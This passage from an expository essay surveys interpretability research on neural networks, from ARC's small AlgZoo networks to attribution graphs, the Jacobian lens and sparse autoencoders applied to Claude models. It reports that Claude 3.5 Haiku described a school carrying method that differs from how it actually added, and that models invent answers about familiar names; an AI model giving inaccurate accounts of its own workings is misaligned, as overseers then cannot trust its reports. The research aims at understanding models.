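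The new account also solved the puzzle of why the networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices much more often than another of the same dimension. A circuit using the more common set needs at least 25 neurons, because there are 5 × 5 pairs of arrows, while a circuit using the other set needs at least 100.

A proof based on this account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues examined those failures, they found that many of the networks really did depart from the account, for example by leaving out some pairs of arrows. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, although all 100 have the features that the two earlier teams described.

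A guarantee of zero can result from a clumsy proof even if the explanation is true, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for the older account may have been too pessimistic. But they also doubt that account because they repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network it cannot fit and got much the same results. Apparently, such experiments are less useful for confirming an explanation than for refuting one.

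The step from 0 to 95 per cent came from a better idea about the weights. The missing-knowledge view predicts this kind of jump, even if the idea used mathematics already in textbooks.

### A network with 432 weights

Researchers still struggle to explain some much smaller networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers, one at a time, and output the position of the second-largest.

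The network for lists of two numbers has ten weights. ARC built a version of it by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. If the list is 5, 3, the network's two neurons hold 5 and 0 after it reads the 5. When it reads the 3, the first neuron gets −5 + 0 + 3 = −2, which becomes 0, and the second gets 5 − 0 − 3 = 2. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, or −2, and the score for the second position is the reverse, or 2. The network therefore chooses the second position, where the 3 is. In effect, it subtracts one number from the other, and the sign of the result determines which position it chooses.

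The trained version does nearly the same thing, but two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this mismatch to calculate that the network should make a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate.

ARC wants to estimate every network's accuracy this way, from the weights and not by trying examples. In practice, the estimate should be at least as accurate as one from random examples using the same amount of computation. ARC's standard for full understanding is stricter and counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation has to take for granted. For the ten-weight network, these came to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection that training had to do.

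For lists of three numbers, the network has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network. For lists of ten numbers, the network that ARC analysed has 432 weights and 16 neurons, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC has failed to understand this one despite substantial effort.

ARC could explain some of the trained network's neurons. One roughly holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Three more have similar roles. ARC used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections to one another, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade one. It had also used approximations whose errors grow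 as the neurons get more complicated, much as in the proofs of Gross and colleagues.

Readers who took up the challenge made some progress. One described four of the neurons in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network encodes its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. These descriptions relied partly on watching the network run, but ARC had asked for an estimate deduced from the weights.

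ARC's standard is demanding. Someone who could say what each of the 16 neurons does could reasonably claim to understand the network, even without an estimate of its accuracy that beats random sampling. But ARC's analysis covers fewer than half of the neurons, so it doesn't meet this more ordinary standard either.

The example also shows how someone could pass Bushnaq's test without understanding the trained network. Any programmer can write a program that finds the second-largest number in a list, and ARC has built a neural network by hand that does the same, but neither explains how the trained network finds it.

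### Networks trained to be readable

Some of the tangle of connections may be avoidable. Leo Gao's optimism about complete understanding is based on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In that paper, he and his colleagues at OpenAI train language models with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

To measure the effect, the researchers chose a set of simple tasks and cut each model down to the smallest part, or circuit, that could still do the task. In the sparse models these circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense models with a comparable loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit from a model, performance on the task collapsed. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

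A sparse model, which can use only a few of its possible connections, needs more computing power than a standard model that predicts text equally well. It has to be much larger, and ordinary chips save little time by skipping zeros scattered through a table of weights. Replacing a company's best chatbot with a sparse one would therefore be expensive.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in dense models. The comparison included Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights.

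Two models can therefore predict text about equally well yet differ greatly in how hard they are to interpret. At least for simple tasks, some of the complexity comes from how people train models and isn't required by the task. That weakens the argument that a capable network has to be as complex as the world it describes, although one would expect that argument to be weakest for simple tasks.

### Few weights, many cases

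Someone who holds the scale view can reply that the number of weights is a poor measure of how much there is to understand. In ARC's 432-weight network, each of 16 neurons either passes on a positive value or outputs zero at each of ten steps. That makes 160 on-or-off settings and up to 2¹⁶⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) patterns, though most of them can never occur. Within any one pattern, the network is a simple formula. ARC explained the ten-weight network by going through its few patterns one by one, and says this approach fails for deeper networks because the number of patterns grows exponentially.

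This is a fair reply, but accepting it means abandoning the simplest version of the scale view. If 432 weights can produce too many cases to check, the difficulty lies in how the parts interact, and adding staff or faster computers would stop helping almost immediately. People would need a description that covers many cases at once. The formula for adding angles does this for modular addition, and the five arrows do it for about half of the shuffling networks.

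Nobody knows whether every small network has such a description. The shuffling networks are an encouraging example, since researchers could easily have declared them inexplicable before Wu and colleagues found the arrows. But ARC's network is wrong on nearly 5 per cent of lists, and a full account would have to explain those mistakes too, which may follow no rule shorter than the weights. Nobody has proved that a short description of this network is impossible, and failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

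It is also unclear how much of this applies to language models. As Stander and colleagues note, researchers studying small networks have advantages that nobody has with real ones. They can test every input, and mathematicians had already worked out the theory of the task. No comparable theory exists for a task such as writing a letter. On the other hand, a very small network may be unusually hard to read for its size, because it has so few neurons that each may have to do several jobs, as in superposition. A large model has more room to keep those jobs separate, and researchers have found that some large language models also add using numbers arranged in circles.

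## How much of a large model's behaviour has been explained?

Researchers have explained only a small part of what any large language model does. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* says that Anthropic's staff do not understand how models do most of what they do. The explained parts include very narrow rules, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and some structure that many different tasks share.

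### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another while a model produced a single token. Anthropic used one to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" through the intermediate step "Texas". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make these graphs.

Because superposition makes neurons hard to read, the researchers train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's layers of neurons using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The largest such network for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on average for each token. The replacement isn't exact. When the researchers ran a network of this kind in place of a smaller model's neurons, it chose the same next token as the original model about half the time, on prompts that the original completed correctly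 but without great confidence.

For any single prompt, researchers can make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly. They add a correction, called an error node, wherever the two models' activations differ, although nobody can interpret these corrections. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

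Next they trace the influence of one feature on another. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to a feature is the sum of each earlier feature's activation times the strength of its connection. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.2. Texas contributes 2 and Dallas contributes 0.6, so most of the input to the "Austin" feature comes from Texas.

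Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune whatever has little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues compared different amounts of pruning for one prompt that the model completes with an acronym. The completeness score in the table below runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the input to a graph's important parts the graph accounts for.

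| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Their usual setting gives the 55-node graph, which a person can study in one sitting. They then group related features by hand. The proofs of Gross and colleagues involved a similar trade-off, but their explanation covered every input, while this one covers a single token.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which showed that the Texas step affects the answer. But *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) also reports direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines the two-step route with something like a memorised shortcut. Nearly every prompt the researchers investigated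 had several routes operating in parallel.

The same method partly explains how a model rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line, and they also affected the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. They found such features in only about half the poems they looked at, so either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans.

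According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have together replicated and extended the results.

### 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it estimates the size of the total and works out the last digit separately, which isn't how schools teach two-digit addition.

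Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92", which gives the approximate size. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair, which works like an entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums and leads to "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although the same pattern would have given a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6. The two routes do seem to be separate, since interfering with one left the other mostly intact, but the exact answers are harder to explain.

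There is a general reason why the model needs something like a table. A neuron adds up its inputs and is active only if the total is positive. Write f(a) for the input it gets from the first number and g(b) for the input from the second. Whatever f and g are,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

A neuron that detects "the sum is 5" must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input must be positive for each pair. Those two inputs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of these must also be positive, and the neuron is then active for a pair whose sum is not 5. No neuron can therefore get from the two numbers to their sum in one step, and the entries in the table provide an intermediate step. This short argument about how neurons work partly explains a small rule that seems arbitrary.

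Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. But the graph for this prompt contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions in its training text, but learned to add by a separate process. Because a model can describe the method people use instead of its own, simply asking it how it works is not a reliable way to reduce its opacity.

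### Many small rules

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They found that some individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers being added and others to patterns in the result, with varying precision. Ameisen and colleagues found the same kinds of rule with a different method, but prefer to call them a graph of heuristics because simple rules feed into more exact ones. Almost none of the features represented the full answer until the last layers.

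The number of rules is large. A child who adds in columns needs to know 100 single-digit sums and the rule for carrying. In the smaller model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. The model itself may use fewer rules, because the method tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, and some of the 2,931 may be products of that splitting. But addition is about the tidiest task a language model performs, so a less tidy one, such as writing a condolence letter, probably takes at least as many rules.

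But the same calculation may also have a shorter description. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who worked on addition at the same time, studied how models represent numbers. They found parts of the activations that track a number's size and its remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, much as in the clock method that small networks use for modular addition. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features are essentially rough and precise versions of that method, although a few, such as one for sums that begin with 95, don't fit. The many rules visible in single neurons are real, but the calculation looks so complicated partly because it is described neuron by neuron. The geometry of the numbers can be described with a handful of circles.

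The rules are also broader than they look, because a single rule can serve many tasks that have nothing in common except the sum they require. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the feature for "6 plus 9" was active. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The current period had begun at minute 6, so it would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998.

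### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate rests on their own judgement, and they chose the published examples from the successes. They write that even in those examples, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One large omission from the graphs is an explanation of attention. A model that reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" will continue with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", which is true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the model found that word. At least in small models, attention finds it by searching for a word that previously followed "Aunt". The graphs can't include this because the researchers copy the attention patterns without explaining them. Similarly,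 on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because features marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the answer.

The error nodes can hide the cause of a behaviour. Haiku refused when asked to write malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and spelling. The graph represented the scrambled words almost entirely with error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

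The graphs also include only active features, so they omit features that may matter because something has switched them off. Haiku seems to have features for "can't answer the question" that are active by default, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. The model can therefore invent an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. Explaining the invented answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, a method that works if one already suspects which inactive features matter.

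Reading the graphs also takes time. Once a graph exists, a trained person usually needs one or two hours to get the overall picture, and testing it takes longer. At an hour and a half each, a million prompts would take 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 750 people. A company could hire that many people, but on present evidence they would be satisfied with about 250,000 of the million graphs.

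### Structure that many tasks share

There is good evidence that a large model does not have separate rules for every language, subject and kind of question, so they don't all have to be explained separately. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had labelled as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. Haiku also shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, especially between languages with different scripts.

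Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe something more general. They studied newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For any layer, the tool measures how a slight change in the activations would change the model's scores for every word, both for the next token and for later ones. The effect varies with the context, so they average it over a thousand prompts:

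J = average of (change in the final activations ÷ change in the activations at this layer)

J is a large table of numbers. The researchers multiply a layer's activations by J, then apply the calculation the model uses to turn its final activations into scores. This produces a ranked list of words that the activations dispose the model to write at some point. Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. The "J-space" is everything that can be built by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

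The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, while Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks highly in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, and the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

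A single swap can also change the answers to different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. They therefore compare the J-space with the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, though they take no position on whether the models have experiences. A shared format of this kind could greatly reduce the number of links a model needs. If a model had 100 ways to work out which country a text is about and 100 uses for the answer, it would need 200 links with a shared format, rather than 10,000 without one. However, not all swaps worked as well as the France one. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers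 doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

The J-space is a small part of the activations but has a large effect on this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of an intermediate step, such as a country that the prompt only hints at, into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and everything else. Swapping only the J-space part gave the expected answer on 61 per cent of prompts, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped everything else. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant part of the J-space fixed.

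Some reasoning looks like the method taught at school. Opus 4.5, a larger model, correctly answers 49 when given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens ranks 21 first at one depth, 42 first about eight per cent of the model's depth later, and 49 first only near the end. So a language model can use parallel rules to add two numbers and still do a longer calculation in the order a person would.

### What happens outside the workspace

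Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, including writing fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated the division with passages in Spanish. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and asked the model for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it still represented the language in some form that the replacement didn't affect.

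They also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across a range of layers. The model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but it did much worse at translating, writing sonnets and answering questions with an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it then didn't have to hold the steps internally.

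If a language model is a large collection of rules of thumb, the J-space looks like part of how those rules exchange results. It is a fairly simple idea that applies to many tasks, which is what Bushnaq hoped for. But it doesn't explain how the model works out that the animal is a spider, or how it gets from "spider" to 8. Someone who tried to write a talking program from this account would know to include a shared scratchpad, but would still have to invent nearly everything that reads from it and writes to it.

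The tool also has limits. It has a direction only for single-token concepts, so "prompt injection", a kind of attack on AI systems, appears as two unrelated words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list of "dog", "bites" and "man" wouldn't show who bit whom. Some lists make no sense. The tool finds almost nothing in about the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether this reflects the model or a fault in the tool. They also can't predict whether the model will use the J-space for a new task.

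Outsiders have had some part in checking the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, write that Anthropic's report evolved partly in response to their queries. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces them as neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. Anyone can also apply the lens to models with public weights, and Hugging Face, which hosts such models, works through a small example in its explainer *J-Space*. Neither the queries nor the example is an independent replication of the main experiments.

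### How much is stored data

Some of a model's weights must hold facts that follow from no principle, such as the link between balloons and clowns. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated how much a language model can memorise. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that gives

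70 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 31 × 10⁹ bytes

or about 31 gigabytes, roughly the text of ten thousand thick textbooks. This extrapolates from much smaller models, and it is a ceiling on what the model could store, which may be well above the amount of rote knowledge in a working chatbot.

At 16 bits per weight, the model's file takes up 140 gigabytes, more than four times its capacity for memorised data. The file is probably longer than it needs to be, but shortening it by a factor of about four wouldn't help a human reader.

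Ten trillion tokens of training text, at around four bytes each, come to 40 terabytes, and 31 gigabytes is less than a thousandth of that. A model can't do well on that much text by storing it. It has to find regularities, and an explanation would need to describe them.

The facts a model stores are a problem of volume, like the entries in a telephone directory, but people understand only part of how the model looks one up. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. The word "sport" promotes the names of all sports, while features for Jordan promote basketball and suppress football. The model gets from the tokens of his name to the stored facts about him through what they call a complex set of mechanisms, which they did not separate.

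### Smaller models with the same scores

Many large models are apparently bigger than they need to be, a possibility Hendrycks and Hiscott raised. *Densing Law of LLMs*, by Xiao and colleagues, compares a model's actual size with the size a reference series of models would need to get the same test scores. By this measure, the best open models' ability per weight has doubled about every three and a half months, or grown about elevenfold a year. If the trend holds, a model with 6.5 billion weights can match the scores of a 70-billion-weight model from the year before.

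This refutes the claim that such scores require a particular number of weights. It is weaker evidence that anyone can simplify a given large model. The small model is a new one with its own training, and equal scores don't show that it works in the same way or stores the same facts. Morris and colleagues estimate that 6.5 billion weights can hold at most about 3 gigabytes of memorised data, so much of what the larger model could store wouldn't fit. Tests contain few questions about obscure villages, so a model can lack such facts and still score as well.

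A factor of 11 is also tiny compared with the factor of a billion between a terabyte of weights and a paragraph. A smaller model isn't necessarily easier to understand, as ARC found with a model of 432 weights.

### More labour or better ideas

With more staff and computers, researchers could label more features, trace more prompts and catalogue more facts. Ameisen and colleagues found that their replacement networks improved steadily as they added features, though with diminishing returns. Larger replacement networks would presumably turn some of what now appears as error into readable features. This is what we would expect if opacity is a matter of scale.

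But the biggest improvement came from a new design in which each feature can contribute to the output of all later layers, not just its own. On one example prompt, with ten million features in both cases, this raised from 37 to 61 per cent the share of influence that the graph could trace entirely through features, although the more lenient completeness score hardly changed. The gain may be partly illusory. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the old design showed seven Copenhagen features activating one another in a row, and the new one merged them into a single step. The merged version is easier to read, but it is less accurate if the model really does work through the sequence.

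The Jacobian lens also came more from a better idea than from a bigger effort. Once someone has calculated J, using the lens takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer. It refines an older tool, the logit lens, which skips the averaging. Gurnee and colleagues say the logit lens captures much of the same structure, but less reliably. So researchers could have seen a good part of the workspace earlier, with the computers they had, if they had known what to look for. That fits the missing-knowledge view. So does attention, where the graphs fail because nobody has found a good way to represent why a model attends where it does. Tracing every pair of features that might be responsible doesn't solve this, because the number of pairs explodes.

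In the *Polymer* reference example, a person can state the rule for 6 and 9 in a sentence, and finding thousands more rules like it is mostly labour. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how the model recognises from a half-finished citation that it should add, and how it determines which two numbers to add.

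## Do interpretability methods fail because of size or for other reasons?

Some interpretability methods fail on large language models because they need too much computing power. But several of the best-documented failures also occur in networks with fewer than ten neurons or in untrained networks with random weights, and more computing power would not fix those.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

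Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One half, the encoder, turns the activations at some point in the model into a much longer list, with one number per feature. The other half, the decoder, stores an arrow for each feature, multiplies each arrow by its feature's number and adds up the results. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to look for. Gradient descent adjusts both halves to lower

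loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is small when the copy is accurate, and the second is small when few features are active. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they give up to have fewer active features.

In the two-neuron colour code, dark red and salmon pink both produce the activations (0.33, 0), so either description reproduces them exactly. But the feature activations add up to 0.33 for dark red and 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 ≈ 2.33 for salmon pink. The second term favours the smaller sum, so the autoencoder will describe the activations as dark red even when the colour was salmon pink.

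The penalty also makes a small error worthwhile. For pure red, (1, 0), with λ = 0.1, the best activation for the red feature is 0.95 instead of 1. This adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the first term but takes 0.005 off the second.

Instead of using a penalty, many newer autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations, such as 32, and set the rest to zero. Anyone who uses this design is also assuming that features are rarely both weakly active and important, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

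### What a larger dictionary would fix

To find out how much an autoencoder misses, researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Sharkey and colleagues report that an autoencoder with 16 million features reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In another experiment, on the small model GPT-2, performance fell by 10 per cent with an autoencoder trained on text for one specific task, and by 40 per cent with one trained on general text.

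Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they are expensive. Suppose a layer uses 1,000 numbers per token and the dictionary has 64 features for each of them, or 64,000 in all. The encoder and decoder then have 64 million weights each, while a standard transformer layer of that width has about 12 million. The dictionary is therefore roughly ten times the size of the layer it is used to explain, and a model with many layers needs one for each. A laboratory with more money can use larger dictionaries, so this limit is one of cost.

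But if researchers keep enlarging the dictionary, they will eventually have one feature for every piece of text they trained it on. The reconstruction would be perfect, and the dictionary would be useless as an explanation because it would just list the examples.

Sharkey and colleagues also describe evidence that the errors aren't random. A simple linear formula can predict much of the error from the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoders systematically miss something structured. Researchers might recover it with better training, or they might need a different method.

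Some problems get worse as the dictionary grows. Suppose a model represents colour and shape by two arrows at right angles, and red triangles are common in its data. If separate "red" and "triangle" features each have an activation of 1, the sum in the penalty is 2. A single "red triangle" feature, whose arrow points halfway between the other two, needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41. If there is room in the dictionary, training will favour the combined feature, although the model represents colour and shape separately. A feature for words that begin with S may also stay off for "snake" because a separate "snake" feature covers it. Someone who read only the label "begins with S" would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter.

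The shortest list of features may not be the list the model uses, and researchers can't work out what to prefer instead just by using a bigger computer. Sharkey and colleagues mention one alternative, minimising the total length of the description instead of the number of active features, but they think that perhaps no such simple stand-in for interpretability will work.

The features also depend on the text the autoencoder is trained on. In one study that Sharkey and colleagues cite, autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations did. Researchers hoped autoencoders would find the model's basic units, but those units shouldn't change with the text used to look for them. Autoencoders do sometimes find what researchers want, though not reliably. Another study found a single feature that distinguished grammatical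 from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than the official labels of a standard test.

Even a perfect dictionary of a model's features would not show how they are arranged. Some models, for example, store numbers on a circle to do addition, but the dictionary would list many separate number features and no circle. The dictionary also describes only the model's activations. Researchers need further work, such as attribution graphs, to get from activations to the mechanisms that produce them.

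### Searching for the smallest circuit

Finding a circuit is a search problem, and the number of candidates doubles with each added neuron. A network with 30 neurons has about a billion possible subsets of neurons, and one with 300 has about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If we try every subset, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more neurons, because 2²⁰ is about a million.

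In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that for many versions of circuit discovery, no search method is fast for every network, assuming a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe. In the basic version, the task is to find a set of neurons, within a size limit, that on its own gives the same output as the full network for one input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

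Adolfi and colleagues looked for ways to make finding the smallest circuit easier. Keeping the network shallow doesn't help. Accepting a method that only usually works doesn't help either, and neither does accepting a circuit within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed factor, of the smallest. The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking an answer may take too long. A network with 100 on-or-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a set of test prompts often turn out to be wrong on others.

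Some easier questions can be answered quickly. One is which neurons respond to a given set of examples and not to another. It is also quick to find a circuit that reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then putting the last one back. For a network with 1,000 neurons, this takes at most about 1,000 runs. The circuit is a useful starting point, though it may include many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues note that a popular automated method works in much the same way. They think it produces interesting results because it solves this easier problem, although its users usually want to solve the harder one.

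These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every possible network, but trained networks might be much easier. Making school timetables is also NP-hard, but schools manage to do it. Engineers have good programs for many NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the basic circuit problem into a form those programs accept. They also say that their results shouldn't stop work in the field. But they doubt that real networks are especially easy cases, because existing methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't behave as they should.

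Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, prove an even stronger result for biology. They show that finding the neurons a behaviour depends on belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists think is harder still, because merely simulating the circuits they consider is that hard. The result doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which produces each token in a fixed number of steps that a computer can easily run.

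The difficulty of finding a circuit partly fits both the scale view and the missing-knowledge view. It comes from the number of possible combinations, which is a matter of size, but more computing power barely reduces it. Knowing something about how trained networks are organised would help, because researchers could then skip most of the candidates. This difficulty concerns only the time the search takes, so a circuit that took years to find might still be easy to understand.

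### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can also have too many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to calculate XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are at least two sensible ways to do this:

| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
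|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One method calculates "at least one" and "not both" and outputs 1 if both conditions are true. The other calculates "only A" and "only B" and outputs 1 if either is true. The two methods produce the same outputs through different steps, and an account of the mechanism should include which steps the network takes.

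The network is so small that Méloux and colleagues could search it almost exhaustively. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still calculate XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step such as "and" or "or". They found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

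They also worked in the other direction, starting with the two methods in the table and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the method, making the matching change in the neurons, and checking whether the two still gave the same output. Both methods passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to match them to the network.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, although they counted only the sparser circuits. No network had just one interpretation. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, the only part they examined.

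Many of the 85 circuits may be backups, like the engines of an aeroplane that can fly on either of its two, and this kind of redundancy doesn't make a system mysterious. Backups don't explain why one circuit has hundreds of interpretations, but XOR has only four different inputs (apart from some random noise that the researchers added), so there are few cases that could rule out a wrong interpretation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of interpretations fell, up to about four tasks. Language models perform many more tasks on many more inputs, which might reduce the number further, but they are also vastly larger, which might increase it, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. Davies and Khakzar note that researchers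 can already find several distinct circuits for one behaviour of a language model, depending on how they carry out the analysis.

One reply is that there doesn't have to be a single right explanation. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Williams and colleagues point out that biologists study the same animal as an organism, a system of organs or a mass of cells without asking which is correct. But the biological comparison doesn't quite fit, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level and purpose of the explanations the same, and they still conflicted.

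The conflict between two explanations may not matter if they are only used to predict and control the network on familiar inputs. It matters for predicting what the network will do on an unfamiliar input, because explanations whose predictions have matched on every test so far can still differ on the next one.

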